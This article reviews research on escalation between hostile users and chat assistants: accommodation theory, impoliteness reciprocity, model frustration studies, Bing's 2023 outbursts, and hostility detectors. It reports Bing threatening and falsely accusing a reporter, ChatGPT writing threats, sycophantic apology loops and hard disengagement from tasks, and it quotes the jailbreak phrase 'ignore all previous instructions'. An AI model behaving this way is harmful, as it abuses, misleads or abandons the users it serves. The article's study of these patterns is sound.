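# How hostile users and language models escalate each other, and how to measure and reduce it

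## What happens when a user turns hostile towards a language model

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of everything before it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use a language model to reply to messages that a person types. Most of these conversations stay civil, but some users turn hostile. Hostility here means insults, threats, contempt or abuse that one party directs at the other. Telling the model that its answer is wrong, even bluntly and for the fifth time, is only criticism. A request for a toxic joke isn't directed hostility either, because the user wants offensive text and isn't targeting the assistant.

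A poor answer can make a user's next request ruder, and a rude request may get a worse answer. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026), a study of politeness towards models in several languages, describes a "downward spiral" in which rude prompts bring less useful results and users then become ruder. This was a hunch from everyday use that motivated the experiments, so it is not yet evidence. Escalation, in the stricter sense, is a rise in hostility over successive turns in which each party's turn makes a harsher reply more likely. De-escalation means replying in a way that lowers the other party's hostility over the following turns.

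### How earlier turns enter the next reply

The model keeps nothing between messages, so the software around it resends the whole conversation each time the user writes. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's guide for programmers who build on its model Claude, explains that by default the programmer sends the full history with every request. The programmer can also write earlier assistant messages that Claude never produced. When a user's fourth message is an insult, the model receives the original request, the complaints, its own failed answers, any apologies in them, and the insult as one text to continue.

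The model's own earlier replies in that text strongly influence what it writes next. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) examined 729 replies by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in real conversations. About 14% of them repeated an error, an invention or a habit of style from an earlier reply. In one case, a user asked for code that used one statistical method and later asked for a different method. The model kept a setting that belonged only to the first method, which broke the new code. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier replies with filler of the same length, keeping the user's messages unchanged, and the problem disappeared in all 96 cases they retested. The test somewhat favours this result, because filler contains no old error to carry over, but it does show that length alone was not the cause. In one rerun, GPT-5.2 apologised for the filler as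 if it had written it, saying that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies".

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) puts the same point as an inequality:

$$p(\text{correct} \mid U_t, A_{t-1}) < p(\text{correct} \mid U_t)$$

Here $U_t$ is all the user's messages up to turn $t$, and $A_{t-1}$ is all the assistant's replies before that turn. When the user explains a task bit by bit, the model is on average less likely to be right if it sees its own past replies as well as the user's messages than if it sees the user's messages alone. An early misreading stays in the history and makes later answers more likely to repeat it, even after the user has supplied the information to correct it, so the model seems to the user to be ignoring what they say.

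Tone builds up in a similar way. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models number puzzles with no solution and rejected every answer with lines such as "No, that's not right." They scored each reply for expressed frustration from 0 to 10. The larger of the two Gemma 3 models they tested rose from an average of 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. When they replaced Gemma's earlier replies with a placeholder, so that it saw the rejections but not its own reactions, about 14% of replies scored 5 or more by the fifth turn, compared with roughly 80% with the history intact. When they kept the history but replaced the rejections with "Okay" or "Continue", frustration did not rise. This suggests that the user's rejections and the model's own earlier replies both contributed to the increase. Gemma is unusually susceptible, though. Outside Google's Gemma and Gemini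 families, fewer than 1% of the eight-turn conversations reached a score of 5. The scale also measures distress in the model's text, not hostility towards the user.

### How developers make and test an assistant

Developers build an assistant in stages, starting with a base model that they train only to predict text. When its input contains an insult, a base model continues the text the way similar texts tend to continue, which might be with a second insult, a moderator's warning or a change of subject.

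Post-training is the training that follows text prediction and turns the base model into an assistant. It commonly includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare replies to the same message and the developer trains the model towards replies that people, or a model of their preferences, rate higher. Because people like agreement, RLHF can also teach a model to placate them at the expense of accuracy, which researchers call sycophancy. Training also affects how models respond to abuse, in different directions for different models.

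A company that builds a product on a model can steer it further with a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation. A bank, for example, could instruct the model to answer only questions about banking and to stay courteous. Anthropic's recent models also accept new system instructions partway through a conversation, so a company could leave guidance on abuse out of the opening instructions and add it only once a user becomes abusive.

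Testing any of this requires angry users, and researchers can't find real ones on demand. They often use a simulated user instead, which is a language model instructed to play the person in a test conversation. Soligo and colleagues had one of Anthropic's Claude models provoke Gemma with dismissal and threats. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) starts from more realistic material, building its simulated users from recorded sessions between people and coding agents, which are assistants that edit files and run commands on their own.

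A judge model is a language model that scores other models' replies, or sometimes the user's messages. In *SWE-WhatIf*, a judge decides whether a person's message pushes back against the agent. It is instructed to weigh the message against the agent's latest turn and not to rely on tone alone. Judges make thousands of scores affordable, but they make mistakes. Soligo and colleagues had a second judge rescore 260 replies, and 78% of its scores fell within one point of the original. The two models agreed fairly well, but this check didn't test whether people would have given the same scores.

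### One exchange and the courses it can take

In an invented example, a user asks an assistant for a short script that adds up her spending by month, and mentions that the file comes from her British bank. The script reads dates in the American format, taking 03/04 as 4 March instead of 3 April, and the total for April comes out too low. When she points out that the total is wrong, the model changes how the script rounds pennies. She replies curtly that April is still wrong. The model apologises and sends the same script with tidier variable names. In her fourth message, she calls the model useless and says a child could add this up.

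Her first three messages contain no hostility, only a request and two complaints. The fourth does, and the conversation can now go several ways.

The model may insult the user back, perhaps by saying that a child would at least have explained the dates. This is mirroring, in which the model's tone moves towards the user's. She still has a wrong total, but she will probably reply to the insult instead of asking about the dates. Models can write such replies. Desmarais, in *ChatGPT mirrors abusive language in heated conversations, study finds*, describes an experiment in which Vittorio Tantucci and Jonathan Culpeper of Lancaster University gave ChatGPT messages from five escalating disputes between people and asked it for the most plausible response. As the disputes grew worse, it produced insults, swearing and threats, including a threat to key someone's car. Some of its replies instead used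 sarcasm, which is a form of implied impoliteness (rudeness without an open insult). ChatGPT was still less rude than the people had been. But it was writing one side of other people's disputes, and it is easier to get an insult from a model that way than by insulting it. The experiment used GPT-4o, which OpenAI says is no longer available.

In an apology loop, the model repeatedly apologises without fixing the fault, and the user grows angrier. For example, the model may apologise, say the user's frustration is justified, and return a "corrected" script that still uses American dates. Each round adds another failure and another apology to the conversation history that the model uses to write its next reply. In puzzle tests by Soligo and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash offered its "deepest, most sincere apologies" for its "frankly astounding inability" to find an answer that did not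 exist. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) found that simply rejecting a model's answers raised its judged frustration in all three settings that used rejection. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) reports that users are more likely to be hostile in the message after an apology than after other replies. Hard problems produce both apologies and anger, so this alone does not show that apologies cause hostility.

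A model can also withdraw. In July 2026, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models for *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, running each through 48 five-turn conversations that began with a harmless task and ended in sustained abuse. They distinguish hard disengagement, where the model states that it will not go on and offers no way to resume, from soft withdrawal, where it steps back but offers a way to resume. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro showed hard disengagement in half of its final replies. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 never did, and offered further help in all 48 of its final replies, but only 7 of them contained any work on the task. In the invented case, such an offer makes no progress on April. The user can accept it, give up, or try a harsher message to see whether that gets her the script.

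The model's remaining option is to stay calm and fix the fault. It explains that the bank's dates put the day first, that the script had assumed the month came first, and that changing one line should raise the April total. It may or may not ask her to stop the insults. She could well send another angry message, since she can still see the failed attempts, but she now has a working script to respond to. Guey and colleagues found substantive work on the task in 38 of 48 final replies from GPT-5.5 and in 44 of 48 from xAI's Grok 4.5, so models can keep working under abuse. Their count does not measure whether the work was correct. A calm reply with another wrong script would leave this user where she was at her third message, but angrier.

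Real conversations mix these patterns. A model may apologise twice and then withdraw, or fix the code but add a sarcastic remark that restarts the argument.

### Bing in February 2023

The best-known case of a public chatbot becoming hostile to its users came early in February 2023, when Microsoft gave a limited group of testers a version of its Bing search engine with a chat function built on OpenAI's technology. The Associated Press story *Is Bing too belligerent?* (O'Brien) recounts a long conversation in which the chatbot threatened to expose the agency's reporter for spreading falsehoods and claimed to have evidence tying the reporter to a murder in the 1990s. According to Fortune (2023), after the reporter challenged the chatbot about its accuracy, it complained of unflattering news coverage, denied having made errors, accused the reporter of spreading falsehoods, and finally compared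 the reporter to Hitler and Pol Pot. The chatbot became hostile in response to questions about its mistakes, and neither account describes the reporter insulting it first.

Microsoft had already offered an explanation in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post of 15 February. It wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions users could provoke Bing into replies outside its "designed tone", because very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering and because the model sometimes reflected the user's tone. Session length cannot be the only cause, since O'Brien reports that Bing turned defensive after only a handful of questions about its past errors.

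Two days later, on 17 February, a second Microsoft post under the heading *The new Bing & Edge* announced a limit of five turns per session and fifty per day, with the context cleared at the end of each session. The limit shortened the text the model had to continue without changing the model itself. It is a crude remedy that also cuts off people with long, friendly tasks, though Microsoft's data showed that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns. But it fits the mechanism, because earlier turns cannot escalate a quarrel once the model no longer receives them. When the Associated Press asked the chatbot for comment, it wrote that it did not recall the conversation and apologised for any misunderstanding, as one would expect if the reporter had opened a new session.

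### Why one turn does not settle the blame

Someone who reads only the fourth message of the invented exchange sees a user abusing an assistant that has just apologised. The earlier turns show that she supplied the decisive fact at the start and got two useless corrections in return. Her message is still an insult, and the assistant would have made the quarrel worse by insulting her back. But a log that records only the insult leaves out the useless corrections, which are the fault someone could fix.

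*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 20,574 real coding sessions. It cites an earlier count in which users pushed back against an agent's output in 41% of turns, but we shouldn't assume that most of those turns were hostile. A model read each session in full to identify what had gone wrong, because a complaint in the eighth turn may make sense only alongside an instruction in the third. Among the 16,118 breakdowns that passed the paper's checks, the most common kind, at 38%, was an agent breaking a constraint the developer had stated.

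It is also a mistake to hold the model responsible for all the abuse it receives. Some users open with an insult or a threat. Zeng and colleagues found that hostility varied far more between models in users' first messages than in messages that followed a reply, which suggests that much of the difference comes from who chooses to use each model and what they want to try. Insults and threats also became more frequent as sessions went on, so something within the conversation matters too. A transcript cannot show what happened to the user beforehand or what she would have written after a different reply. To learn the effect of a different reply, researchers have to keep the conversation the same up to a given point, vary the model's next turn, and compare how users respond.

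### The practical questions

For anyone who has to deal with such exchanges in a working product, the later questions here depend on answers to the earlier ones:

1. How do people come to sound like one another in conversation, and how do their quarrels escalate?
2. How can one score hostility turn by turn, so that "April is still wrong" and "you are useless" do not get the same mark?
3. Does the model mirror its user's tone?
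4. What does the model do that tends to come before more hostility, and does it cause it?
5. Which part of the model's training produced the behaviour?
6. Which de-escalation techniques from human practice suit a conversation with a machine?
7. How does a developer build them into a model without also teaching it to placate?
8. When should a model set a limit, and when should it leave?
9. Does the result work, in the sense that users calm down and also get what they came for?
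10. How much of the advice on all this has good evidence behind it?

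## How people converge and escalate in conversation

### Moving towards the other speaker, or away

People change how they talk depending on whom they are talking to. Howard Giles, a social psychologist, began studying this in the early 1970s with accents and with bilingual speakers who switch languages. His work grew into communication accommodation theory. *Communication Accommodation Theory* (Giles and Ogay, 2007) describes three things a speaker can do. In convergence, the speaker becomes more like the other person in accent, speed, pauses, wording or smiling. In divergence, the speaker emphasizes the differences. In maintenance, the speaker keeps to their own style whatever the other person does. John Dean, President Nixon's counsel, converged when senators questioned him at the Watergate hearings in 1973, adjusting the formality of his language to match that of four of them.

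People converge mainly to win approval, because people tend to like those who resemble them. Convergence also makes a speaker easier to understand. But a student who talks like his professor may impress the professor and lose standing with other students. People diverge mostly to show that they belong to a different group, but sometimes to influence the other person. Giles and Ogay give the example of a professor who answers a loud student softly so that the student will quieten down. This is an early form of an idea that de-escalation training relies on.

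Power affects who converges towards whom. In a 1991 chapter, Giles, Coupland and Coupland cite a study of shops and other businesses in Taiwan, where salespeople converged more towards customers than the reverse. They also cite a study from Quebec, where foremen converged more towards managers than towards workers. The side that needs something from the other usually adjusts more. But people have a sense of how much adjustment is right, and a high-status speaker who adopts the listener's everyday language can sound condescending.

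In one experiment, adults learning Welsh moved their accents away from that of a speaker who insulted them. The learners sat in separate booths and answered a survey read out by a man with a very English accent. After some neutral questions, he arrogantly asked why they were learning a "dying language with a dismal future". The learners broadened their Welsh accents in reply, and some added Welsh words. One woman said nothing for a while and then quietly conjugated an obscene verb into the microphone. Giles and colleagues also describe two experiments in which a French-speaking Belgian spoke to Flemish students in English and provoked them. In the first, about half switched to Flemish, but only when the experimenter had emphasized the division between the two groups and the students knew the speaker was hostile to Flemish aims. In the second, the speaker asked his insulting question in French,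 and nearly all of the students switched.

These people moved away from the speaker in accent and language, and at least one of them was also rude in return. An insulted person can therefore diverge from a speaker's style and match his tone in the same reply. In accommodation theory, verbal abuse can even count as an extreme form of divergence, close to walking out. Asking whether a language model "converges" on an angry user is also too vague, because the model might copy the user's vocabulary while staying polite, or return the insult in its own formal prose.

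### Measuring style with small words

Researchers needed a measure of convergence that works whatever the topic, so they turned to function words, the pronouns, articles, prepositions and similar words that hold sentences together. Speakers rarely choose these consciously. Language style matching compares how often two people use each kind:

$$\text{LSM}_c = 1 - \frac{|a_c - b_c|}{a_c + b_c}$$

Here $a_c$ and $b_c$ are the percentages of each person's words that fall into category $c$. If pronouns make up 12% of one person's words and 8% of the other's, the score for pronouns is $1 - 4/20 = 0.8$. The usual version averages the scores for nine categories, and a pair with identical percentages scores 1. Niederhoffer and Pennebaker, who introduced the idea in 2002, argued that matching reflects engagement, and that two people who pay close attention to each other fall into similar patterns whether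 or not they are enjoying the conversation.

The language style matching score does not show whether either person shifted their style toward the other's, or which of them did. Two people who always use a lot of pronouns will match from the first minute. *Three explanations for the link between language style matching and liking* raises the possibility that matching pairs get on better because they were already alike when they met.

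A second measure gets around part of the difficulty by looking at one reply at a time:

$$\text{Conv}(B \to A, t) = P(B \text{ uses } t \mid A \text{ just used } t) - P(B \text{ uses } t)$$

Suppose B uses a negation such as "not" in 50% of replies overall, but in 60% of replies to messages that contain one. B's convergence on negation is then 0.10. Each speaker gets a separate score, so we can check whether B follows A more than A follows B. In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) applied this measure to function words in two collections of conversations between people. The average was 0.036 in everyday dialogues and about 0.02 in technical-support chats. This means speakers were two to four percentage points more likely than usual to use a kind of word when the other person had just used it. The effect is small and shows up reliably only over thousands of exchanges, so it is hard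 to tell from a single transcript whether someone is converging.

### Whether matching means rapport

Style matching is not a reliable sign that people are getting on. Some early research linked it to mutual interest on speed dates and to couples staying together, but later attempts to tie it to couples' commitment and satisfaction found little. Studies of arguments gave stronger reason to doubt that matching shows people are getting on.

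*Language Style Matching in Romantic Partners Conflict and Support Interactions* reports on 91 couples who were on video as they discussed either a strain in their relationship or a problem that only one of them had. Among couples discussing a strain, those who matched each other's language style more closely were more critical and less caring, and felt less positive. Among couples discussing one partner's problem, those who matched more closely felt more positive, but matching had no link to behaviour. The researchers suggest that matching may amplify whatever tone a conversation already has.

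Ireland and Henderson (2014), in *Language Style Matching, Engagement, and Impasse in Negotiations*, found a similar split in bargaining. They gave 64 pairs 20 minutes to agree on four issues by instant messenger, with each person pursuing only their own gain. Pairs whose language styles matched more were more socially engaged, but they focused less on the task and were more likely to end without a deal. Early matching predicted a friendlier exchange but late matching did not, a difference that a score averaged over the whole conversation would hide.

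Matching can also accompany cooperation, so it isn't a reliable sign of conflict. *Linguistic style matching and negotiation outcome* (Taylor and Thomas, 2008) compared successful and unsuccessful hostage negotiations. In the successful ones, the police negotiator and the hostage taker coordinated their turns better and returned each other's positive emotion. They also talked more about the present than the past, and more about alternatives than about competing. The study covered only nine negotiations, each divided into six stages, so it can suggest a pattern but not establish one. It also can't separate cause from effect, because a hostage taker who is ready to give up may be easier to coordinate with.

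Whether matching accompanies good or bad outcomes seems to depend on the situation. *The Cooperation Link* (2019) reports experiments that varied whether pairs cooperated or competed and whether they had equal power. In one experiment, matching was associated with better results when partners with equal power cooperated and when partners with unequal power competed. The experimenters controlled the situation but only measured matching, so it may have been a by-product of a negotiation that was going well. Niederhoffer and Pennebaker's idea of engagement fits most of this evidence better than rapport or conflict does, since people attend closely to each other both when they flirt and when they fight.

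A rise in style matching therefore can't be used to detect hostility in a conversation with a model or to conclude that the user has calmed down, so hostility has to be measured directly.

### Repaying rudeness

People often answer an insult with another insult. Research on politeness explains this more directly than accommodation theory, which explains why people come to sound alike. In *The principle of (im)politeness reciprocity*, Culpeper and Tantucci (2021) propose that people feel pressure to match the politeness or rudeness they receive or expect, and so maintain a "balance of payments". A polite request creates a credit, which the other person can settle with polite compliance. An insult creates a debit, which a counter-insult of about the same strength settles. Culpeper and Tantucci regard the pressure as mainly moral, because people feel that they owe courtesy for courtesy and are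 entitled to answer an attack.

People can resist the pressure. Someone who answers an insult with pointed calm is still using the principle, because taking the moral high ground only makes sense if both sides know that retaliation was expected. Powerful people can also ignore the principle with fewer consequences. If a manager doesn't return an employee's elaborate thanks, neither of them would treat it as a breach.

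The 2021 evidence came mostly from requests. Matching the other person's level of politeness was by far the most common pattern, and people saw mismatches as clear departures. Some settings had regular exceptions, such as school classrooms, where exchanges often shifted from polite to less polite. This evidence did not show that people trade insults in the same way, a gap that Culpeper, Tantucci and Field (2025) acknowledge and set out to fill in *Impoliteness reciprocity online*. They compared closely matched online and face-to-face disputes. Rudeness was about equally common in both, and people met it with rudeness in both, though escalation, sarcasm and the role of bystanders differed. The online result matters here because people also type to chatbots. It also counts against the common belief that typing in itself makes people ruder.

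The face-to-face disputes were parking arguments that someone had filmed and posted on YouTube. Tantucci and Culpeper later gave the same disputes to ChatGPT in the experiment that Desmarais reports. Their paper on it, *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, includes one of the human arguments with a score for each turn. The score adds up insulting phrases, insulting words and the use of "you", and adjusts for length. In this argument, a man is filming a woman who is driving the wrong way through a car park. He calls her "love" and says that if she touches him he will have her arrested (4.9 points). She swears at him to stop taking pictures (2.5). He says "No" (−1.3, because the turn is shorter than average). Then a passer-by joins in, tells the driver that her mouth is disgusting and asks whether she is a grandmother (9.5). The driver replies mildly, "Listen, I asked her to move."

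Culpeper and colleagues found that this drop is typical when several people attack one person, perhaps because no single reply could retaliate against all of them. In the car park, the drop didn't last. The others kept attacking, and the driver later retaliated.

Across the filmed disputes, rudeness rose while matching stayed steady. That sounds contradictory, because two people who always repay exactly what they receive should stay at the same level. A simple formula shows how both can be true:

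$$h_{t+1} = m\,h_t + g$$

Here $h_t$ is the rudeness of turn $t$, $m$ is the share of it that the next speaker returns, and $g$ is anger from any other source, such as a parking space that is still blocked. If $m = 1$ and $g$ is an invented 0.2, each reply looks like a fair match for the one before, but after 15 turns rudeness has risen by 3 points. On the researchers' scale, the single word "idiot" scores 3 before the adjustment for length. Real quarrels are much less regular, but the formula separates two things that a calm reply might affect, $m$ and $g$. A calm reply can stop the other person from returning insults without removing the grievance.

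Sarcasm is a partial exception to the pattern. About 9% of turns in the human disputes contained implied impoliteness, and the replies to those turns were less rude than usual. This doesn't show that sarcasm calms people, because its targets may be just as offended but have no ready-made answer. In a small earlier study by Culpeper, people tended to rate rudeness as worse when it departed from the standard insults.

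The clips of these disputes show in detail how one turn leads to the next once a quarrel is under way. They can't show how often arguments escalate, because the people who uploaded them had labelled them "rude" or "nasty", so arguments that died down had little chance of being included.

### Spirals and early warnings

Work on conflict in organisations helps to explain why retaliation so often exceeds the original offence. In *Tit for Tat?* (1999), Andersson and Pearson describe how open aggression at work can grow out of incivility, meaning mild rudeness whose intent is unclear, such as a curt email. The recipient has to guess whether the rudeness was deliberate. If they decide it was, they answer a little more sharply, and the first person, who may have meant no offence, now has a real slight to respond to. At some point one of them feels that the other has attacked their identity or dignity,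 and the exchange becomes openly aggressive. The paper is theoretical and has no data of its own, but its argument is useful because it explains how two people can judge the same exchange differently and each believe they are only getting even.

In *Breaking the Bonds of Reciprocity in Negotiations* (1998), Brett, Shapiro and Lytle coded what negotiators said according to whether it concerned the parties' interests, their rights, or their power to hurt each other. Negotiators tended to answer in kind, for example by meeting a threat with a threat, and long runs of arguing over rights and power were associated with one-sided outcomes. A negotiator could interrupt a run by declining to answer in kind or by combining a firm response with a proposal about interests, so a reply doesn't have to be wholly conciliatory to break a spiral.

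Friedman and colleagues (2004) studied disputes between eBay buyers and sellers that had gone to online mediation. When one side expressed anger, the dispute was less likely to end in a settlement, partly because the other side responded angrily. But anger could help the angry side when the other side was vulnerable. This exception matters for an assistant that placates its users, because people who get results by expressing anger have a reason to do it again.

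Some quarrels show signs of trouble before anyone is openly hostile. *Conversations Gone Awry* (Zhang et al., 2018) examined 1,270 discussions between Wikipedia editors that all began politely, half of which later contained a personal attack. The study paired each of these with a discussion that stayed civil, then tested whether people and a computer program could tell which of the two would go wrong from only the first comment and the first reply. People chose correctly 72% of the time and the program about 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Direct questions and sentences that opened with "you" were associated with later attacks, while thanks, greetings and hedges such as "I think" were associated with discussions that stayed civil. Because these signs are weak, a system that acted on them would step into many conversations that were never going to turn hostile.

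### What changes when one party is a model

Giles and Gardikiotis (2025), in *Communication Accommodation Theory*, treat conversation with machines as part of the newest stage of the theory, and there is some evidence that users converge toward machines as they do toward people. In Blevins's data, people talking to ChatGPT converged on its function words with an average score of 0.035, well within the range for people talking to each other. The clear difference was in negation, where users scored 0.081 but speakers in the two human collections showed no reliable convergence. Blevins suggests that this may be because ChatGPT converged so strongly on negation. The conversations involved older models and ordinary requests, so they don't show how angry users behave, but they are a reason not to assume that people stop adapting when they know they are talking to software.

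Users may not feel any duty to return a model's politeness. The pressure to reciprocate is moral, and it weakens when one party has much more power. A user can close the window or switch to another assistant, and has no obligation to the model of the kind they might have to a shop assistant. A courteous reply from a model may therefore prompt less courtesy than the same reply from a person. In the spending script example, the user may feel no need to respond politely to "You're right to be frustrated", particularly while April is still wrong.

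Language models lack some of the usual reasons to retaliate. People under attack defend their face, the linguists' term for the public image a person wants others to respect. They also get tired and carry a bad mood into the next conversation. A model has no reputation among friends to protect and does not tire. It can still reply with hostility, because it learns from text in which people with these motives answered insults with insults. In its quarrel with the Associated Press reporter, the Bing chatbot wrote much as a person protecting their face might. Earlier insults also stay in the conversation history, where they can affect the model's later replies somewhat as a grudge would.

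Accommodation theory also gives a reason to expect a model to placate an angry user. Salespeople converge more than their customers do because the customers have the power. An assistant is in the salesperson's position, and RLHF adds a reward for approval. The pattern of human quarrels, however, would lead the model to answer back. Neither theory predicts which tendency will be stronger, and the result may differ between models or between the second turn and the twentieth. To find out, researchers need to compare replies to the same request with and without the hostility, because otherwise a model that copies every user's style would seem to be reacting to anger.

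Most chats have no bystanders, so the restraint people show when several others turn on them has little chance to appear. The difference between repaying an insult and acting on a grievance should still hold in chats. In the formula, a model that never returns hostility brings its own contribution close to zero, so the user's next message depends mainly on $g$, which in the spending example is the wrong total for April.

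The early signs from Wikipedia are the least likely to carry over to chats with a language model. Editors greet one another and hedge because they are dealing with colleagues. Someone who opens a chat with "Fix the date column" is giving a normal instruction, so bluntness that hinted at trouble between two editors may not be a warning sign there.

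## Scoring hostility turn by turn

Researchers need to score every message from both the user and the model to find out whether the model copies the user's hostility, or whether one of its replies made the user angrier. They should finish scoring before asking who influenced whom, because someone who already believes the model provoked the user may score its replies more harshly.

### Counting insults by hand

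The Lancaster linguists scored the car-park argument by counting features of each turn. *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* gives the formula, which comes from the earlier *Impoliteness reciprocity online*:

$$\text{score} = 2C + W + Y + L$$

$C$ is the number of impolite constructions, which are fixed patterns such as "you are a [insult]" or "you ought to be ashamed". $W$ is the number of insulting or taboo words in those constructions. $Y$ is 1 if the turn aims the rudeness at "you" and 0 otherwise. $L$ is the number of words in the turn, rescaled so that a turn of average length gets 0 and a turn one standard deviation longer gets 1.

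Leaving length aside, "idiot" scores 3, with 2 points for the construction (calling someone a name) and 1 for the word. "Fucking idiot" contains a second taboo word and scores 4. "You fucking idiot" also names its target and scores 5. The car-park argument shows how the parts add up in longer turns:

| Turn | $2C$ | $W$ | $Y$ | $L$ | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man filming threatens the driver with arrest (20 words) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.9 | 4.9 |
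| The driver swears at him to stop taking pictures (6 words) | 2 | 1 | 0 | −0.4 | 2.5 |
| He says "No" (1 word) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| A passer-by calls the driver's mouth disgusting and says she ought to be ashamed (24 words) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2.6 | 9.5 |

The parts of the driver's turn add up to 2.6 and those of the passer-by's turn to 9.6. The published scores are each 0.1 lower, probably because of rounding.

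The length term $L$ inflates the scores of long replies in chats with a model. In these four turns, about six extra words add one point, as much as another swear word. This may be reasonable in a car park, where an average turn has around eight words and a longer one suggests more effort. On the same scale, a courteous 200-word reply from an assistant would get about 31 points for its length alone. Dropping $L$ and reporting the other three counts is safer for chat transcripts.

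Mitiaeva and Xiao (2026), in *Talking Past the Machine*, treat length the opposite way. They count 32 markers of politeness and rudeness, including swearing, and divide each count by the length of the turn. This keeps long turns from scoring higher just because they are long, but a single insult in a long turn barely raises the score. They also group swearing with words for positive and negative emotion, so "Wow. That's pretty cool." scores high in the same group as a string of curses. To measure hostility, a researcher would have to use the swearing rate by itself.

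The Lancaster score leaves out sarcasm and other implied impoliteness, which the researchers record separately as present or absent. The man filming calls the driver "love", which they read as mock politeness, but the word adds nothing to his score. In the spending example, "You're useless" would score 4 before length is counted, while "a child could add this up" would score 0, although the user may mean it as the worse insult. The score measures how much conventional rudeness a speaker puts into a turn and whether it has a clear target, not how the other person takes it, so "you idiot" scores the same whether a laughing friend or a furious stranger says it.

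The researchers accepted these limits in exchange for features that different people count in the same way. People had to do all the counting. On a 20% sample of the turns, agreement between coders was 0.87 for the counts, where 1 is perfect. For yes-or-no labels such as sarcasm, it was 0.74 on kappa, where 0 means coders agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 means they always agree.

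### Two automatic detectors that disagree

The cheapest automatic method is a list of word patterns. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reports that leaked code from Anthropic's coding assistant appeared to flag profanity, insults and phrases such as "this sucks". Alex Kim, a developer who analysed the leak, told the magazine that patterns cost nothing to run, while checking every message with a language model would be expensive. He described the flag as a measure of whether frustration rises or falls between releases. A crude detector can track that change if it makes about the same mistakes in each release. It can't show how often users abuse the assistant, because "this sucks" may refer to the user's own code.

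In September 2026, Zeng and colleagues compared a much longer pattern list with OpenAI's moderation classifier, a model that labels each message for harmful content such as harassment, hate, sexual material or violence. They used 777,453 English conversations from 2023, containing about 1.5 million user messages. Their list has eight categories, including insults, threats, profanity and jailbreak coercion (pressing the model to drop its safety rules). The main comparison used only the harassment and hate labels from the classifier.

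The lexicon flagged 31,755 user messages and the classifier flagged 16,484, but only 3,240 messages were in both groups. Dividing those 3,240 by the 44,999 messages that at least one detector flagged gives 0.07, a measure of overlap called the Jaccard index. Kappa compares the agreement between the detectors with what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.9721 - 0.9683}{1 - 0.9683} \approx 0.12$$

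Here $p_o$ is the share of messages that both detectors labeled the same way, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. The detectors agreed on 97% of messages, but both left nearly everything unflagged, so two detectors that flagged messages at random at the same rates would have agreed almost as often.

The classifier and the lexicon disagree mainly because they detect different things. "Ignore all previous instructions" contains nothing toxic, so the classifier doesn't flag it, but the lexicon flags it as a jailbreak. The classifier flags a request for a racist story, although the request isn't hostile towards the assistant. Zeng and colleagues checked 223 messages that only the classifier had flagged for harassment or hate, and found that just 8.1% were aimed at the assistant. Many of the others followed a template that told the model to play a member of some group and "say something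 toxic". Of the messages that both detectors flagged, only 35% were aimed at the assistant. Most of the rest were erotica and roleplay full of swearing.

A moderation tool used to count angry users will mostly count people who want toxic text. The two groups need different responses, because a calmer tone from the assistant doesn't address a request for a racist story.

### From 5% of messages to 0.90%

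Precision is the share of a detector's flags that are correct. Zeng and colleagues estimated it for each lexicon category by having a judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, read up to 80 flagged messages. A flag counted as correct only if the user was speaking in their own voice, was addressing the assistant, and was doing what the category describes. Flags on quotations, fiction, code and text pasted for translation counted as mistakes.

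| Category | Example of what it looks for | User messages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak coercion | "ignore all previous instructions" | 0.43% | 82.4% |
| Sexual coercion | pressure for explicit content | 0.45% | 73.1% |
| Threats | "I'll delete you" | 0.023% | 49.3% |
| False authority | "I work for OpenAI" | 0.002% | 39.1% |
| Insults | "you're useless" | 0.086% | 30.0% |
| Demands | "get to the point" | 0.45% | 16.5% |
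| Profanity | "crap", "wtf" | 0.79% | 11.5% |
| Identity hate | slurs | 0.010% | 1.3% |

Jailbreak prompts use stock phrases that rarely occur elsewhere, while people swear in stories, in pasted text and about things unrelated to the assistant. The insult patterns match "waste of time" even when it doesn't refer to the model, so asking whether a course is a waste of time would trigger one. The demand patterns include "yes or no", which is common in ordinary classification instructions.

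At least one detector flagged 4.96% of user messages when the classifier's sexual, violence and self-harm labels counted too. Keeping only its harassment and hate labels brings the figure down to 3.00%, the 44,999 messages above. The last step multiplies each group of messages by its precision:

| Flagged by | Messages | Precision | Estimated mistreatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicon only | 28,515 | 39.5% | about 11,260 |
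| Classifier only | 13,244 | 8.1% | about 1,070 |
| Both | 3,240 | 35.0% | about 1,130 |

The total is about 13,470 messages, or 0.90% of all user messages, with a 95% interval from 0.82% to 0.99%. The 39.5% figure is an average over the lexicon's categories, weighted by how often each one matches.

Zeng and colleagues call the result mistreatment of the assistant, which is broader than hostility. Most of it is jailbreak coercion and sexual coercion, neither of which has to contain an insult or a threat. If we count only profanity, insults and threats, and multiply flags by precision, we get about 0.13% of messages. The directed messages that only the classifier caught add roughly 0.07%. On these figures, users were openly hostile to the assistant in about one message in 500. Repetition also complicates the count, because 37% of the messages flagged by the lexicon or the classifier were exact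 copies of earlier flagged ones. The lexicon's 6,403 jailbreak flags came from only 2,199 different texts.

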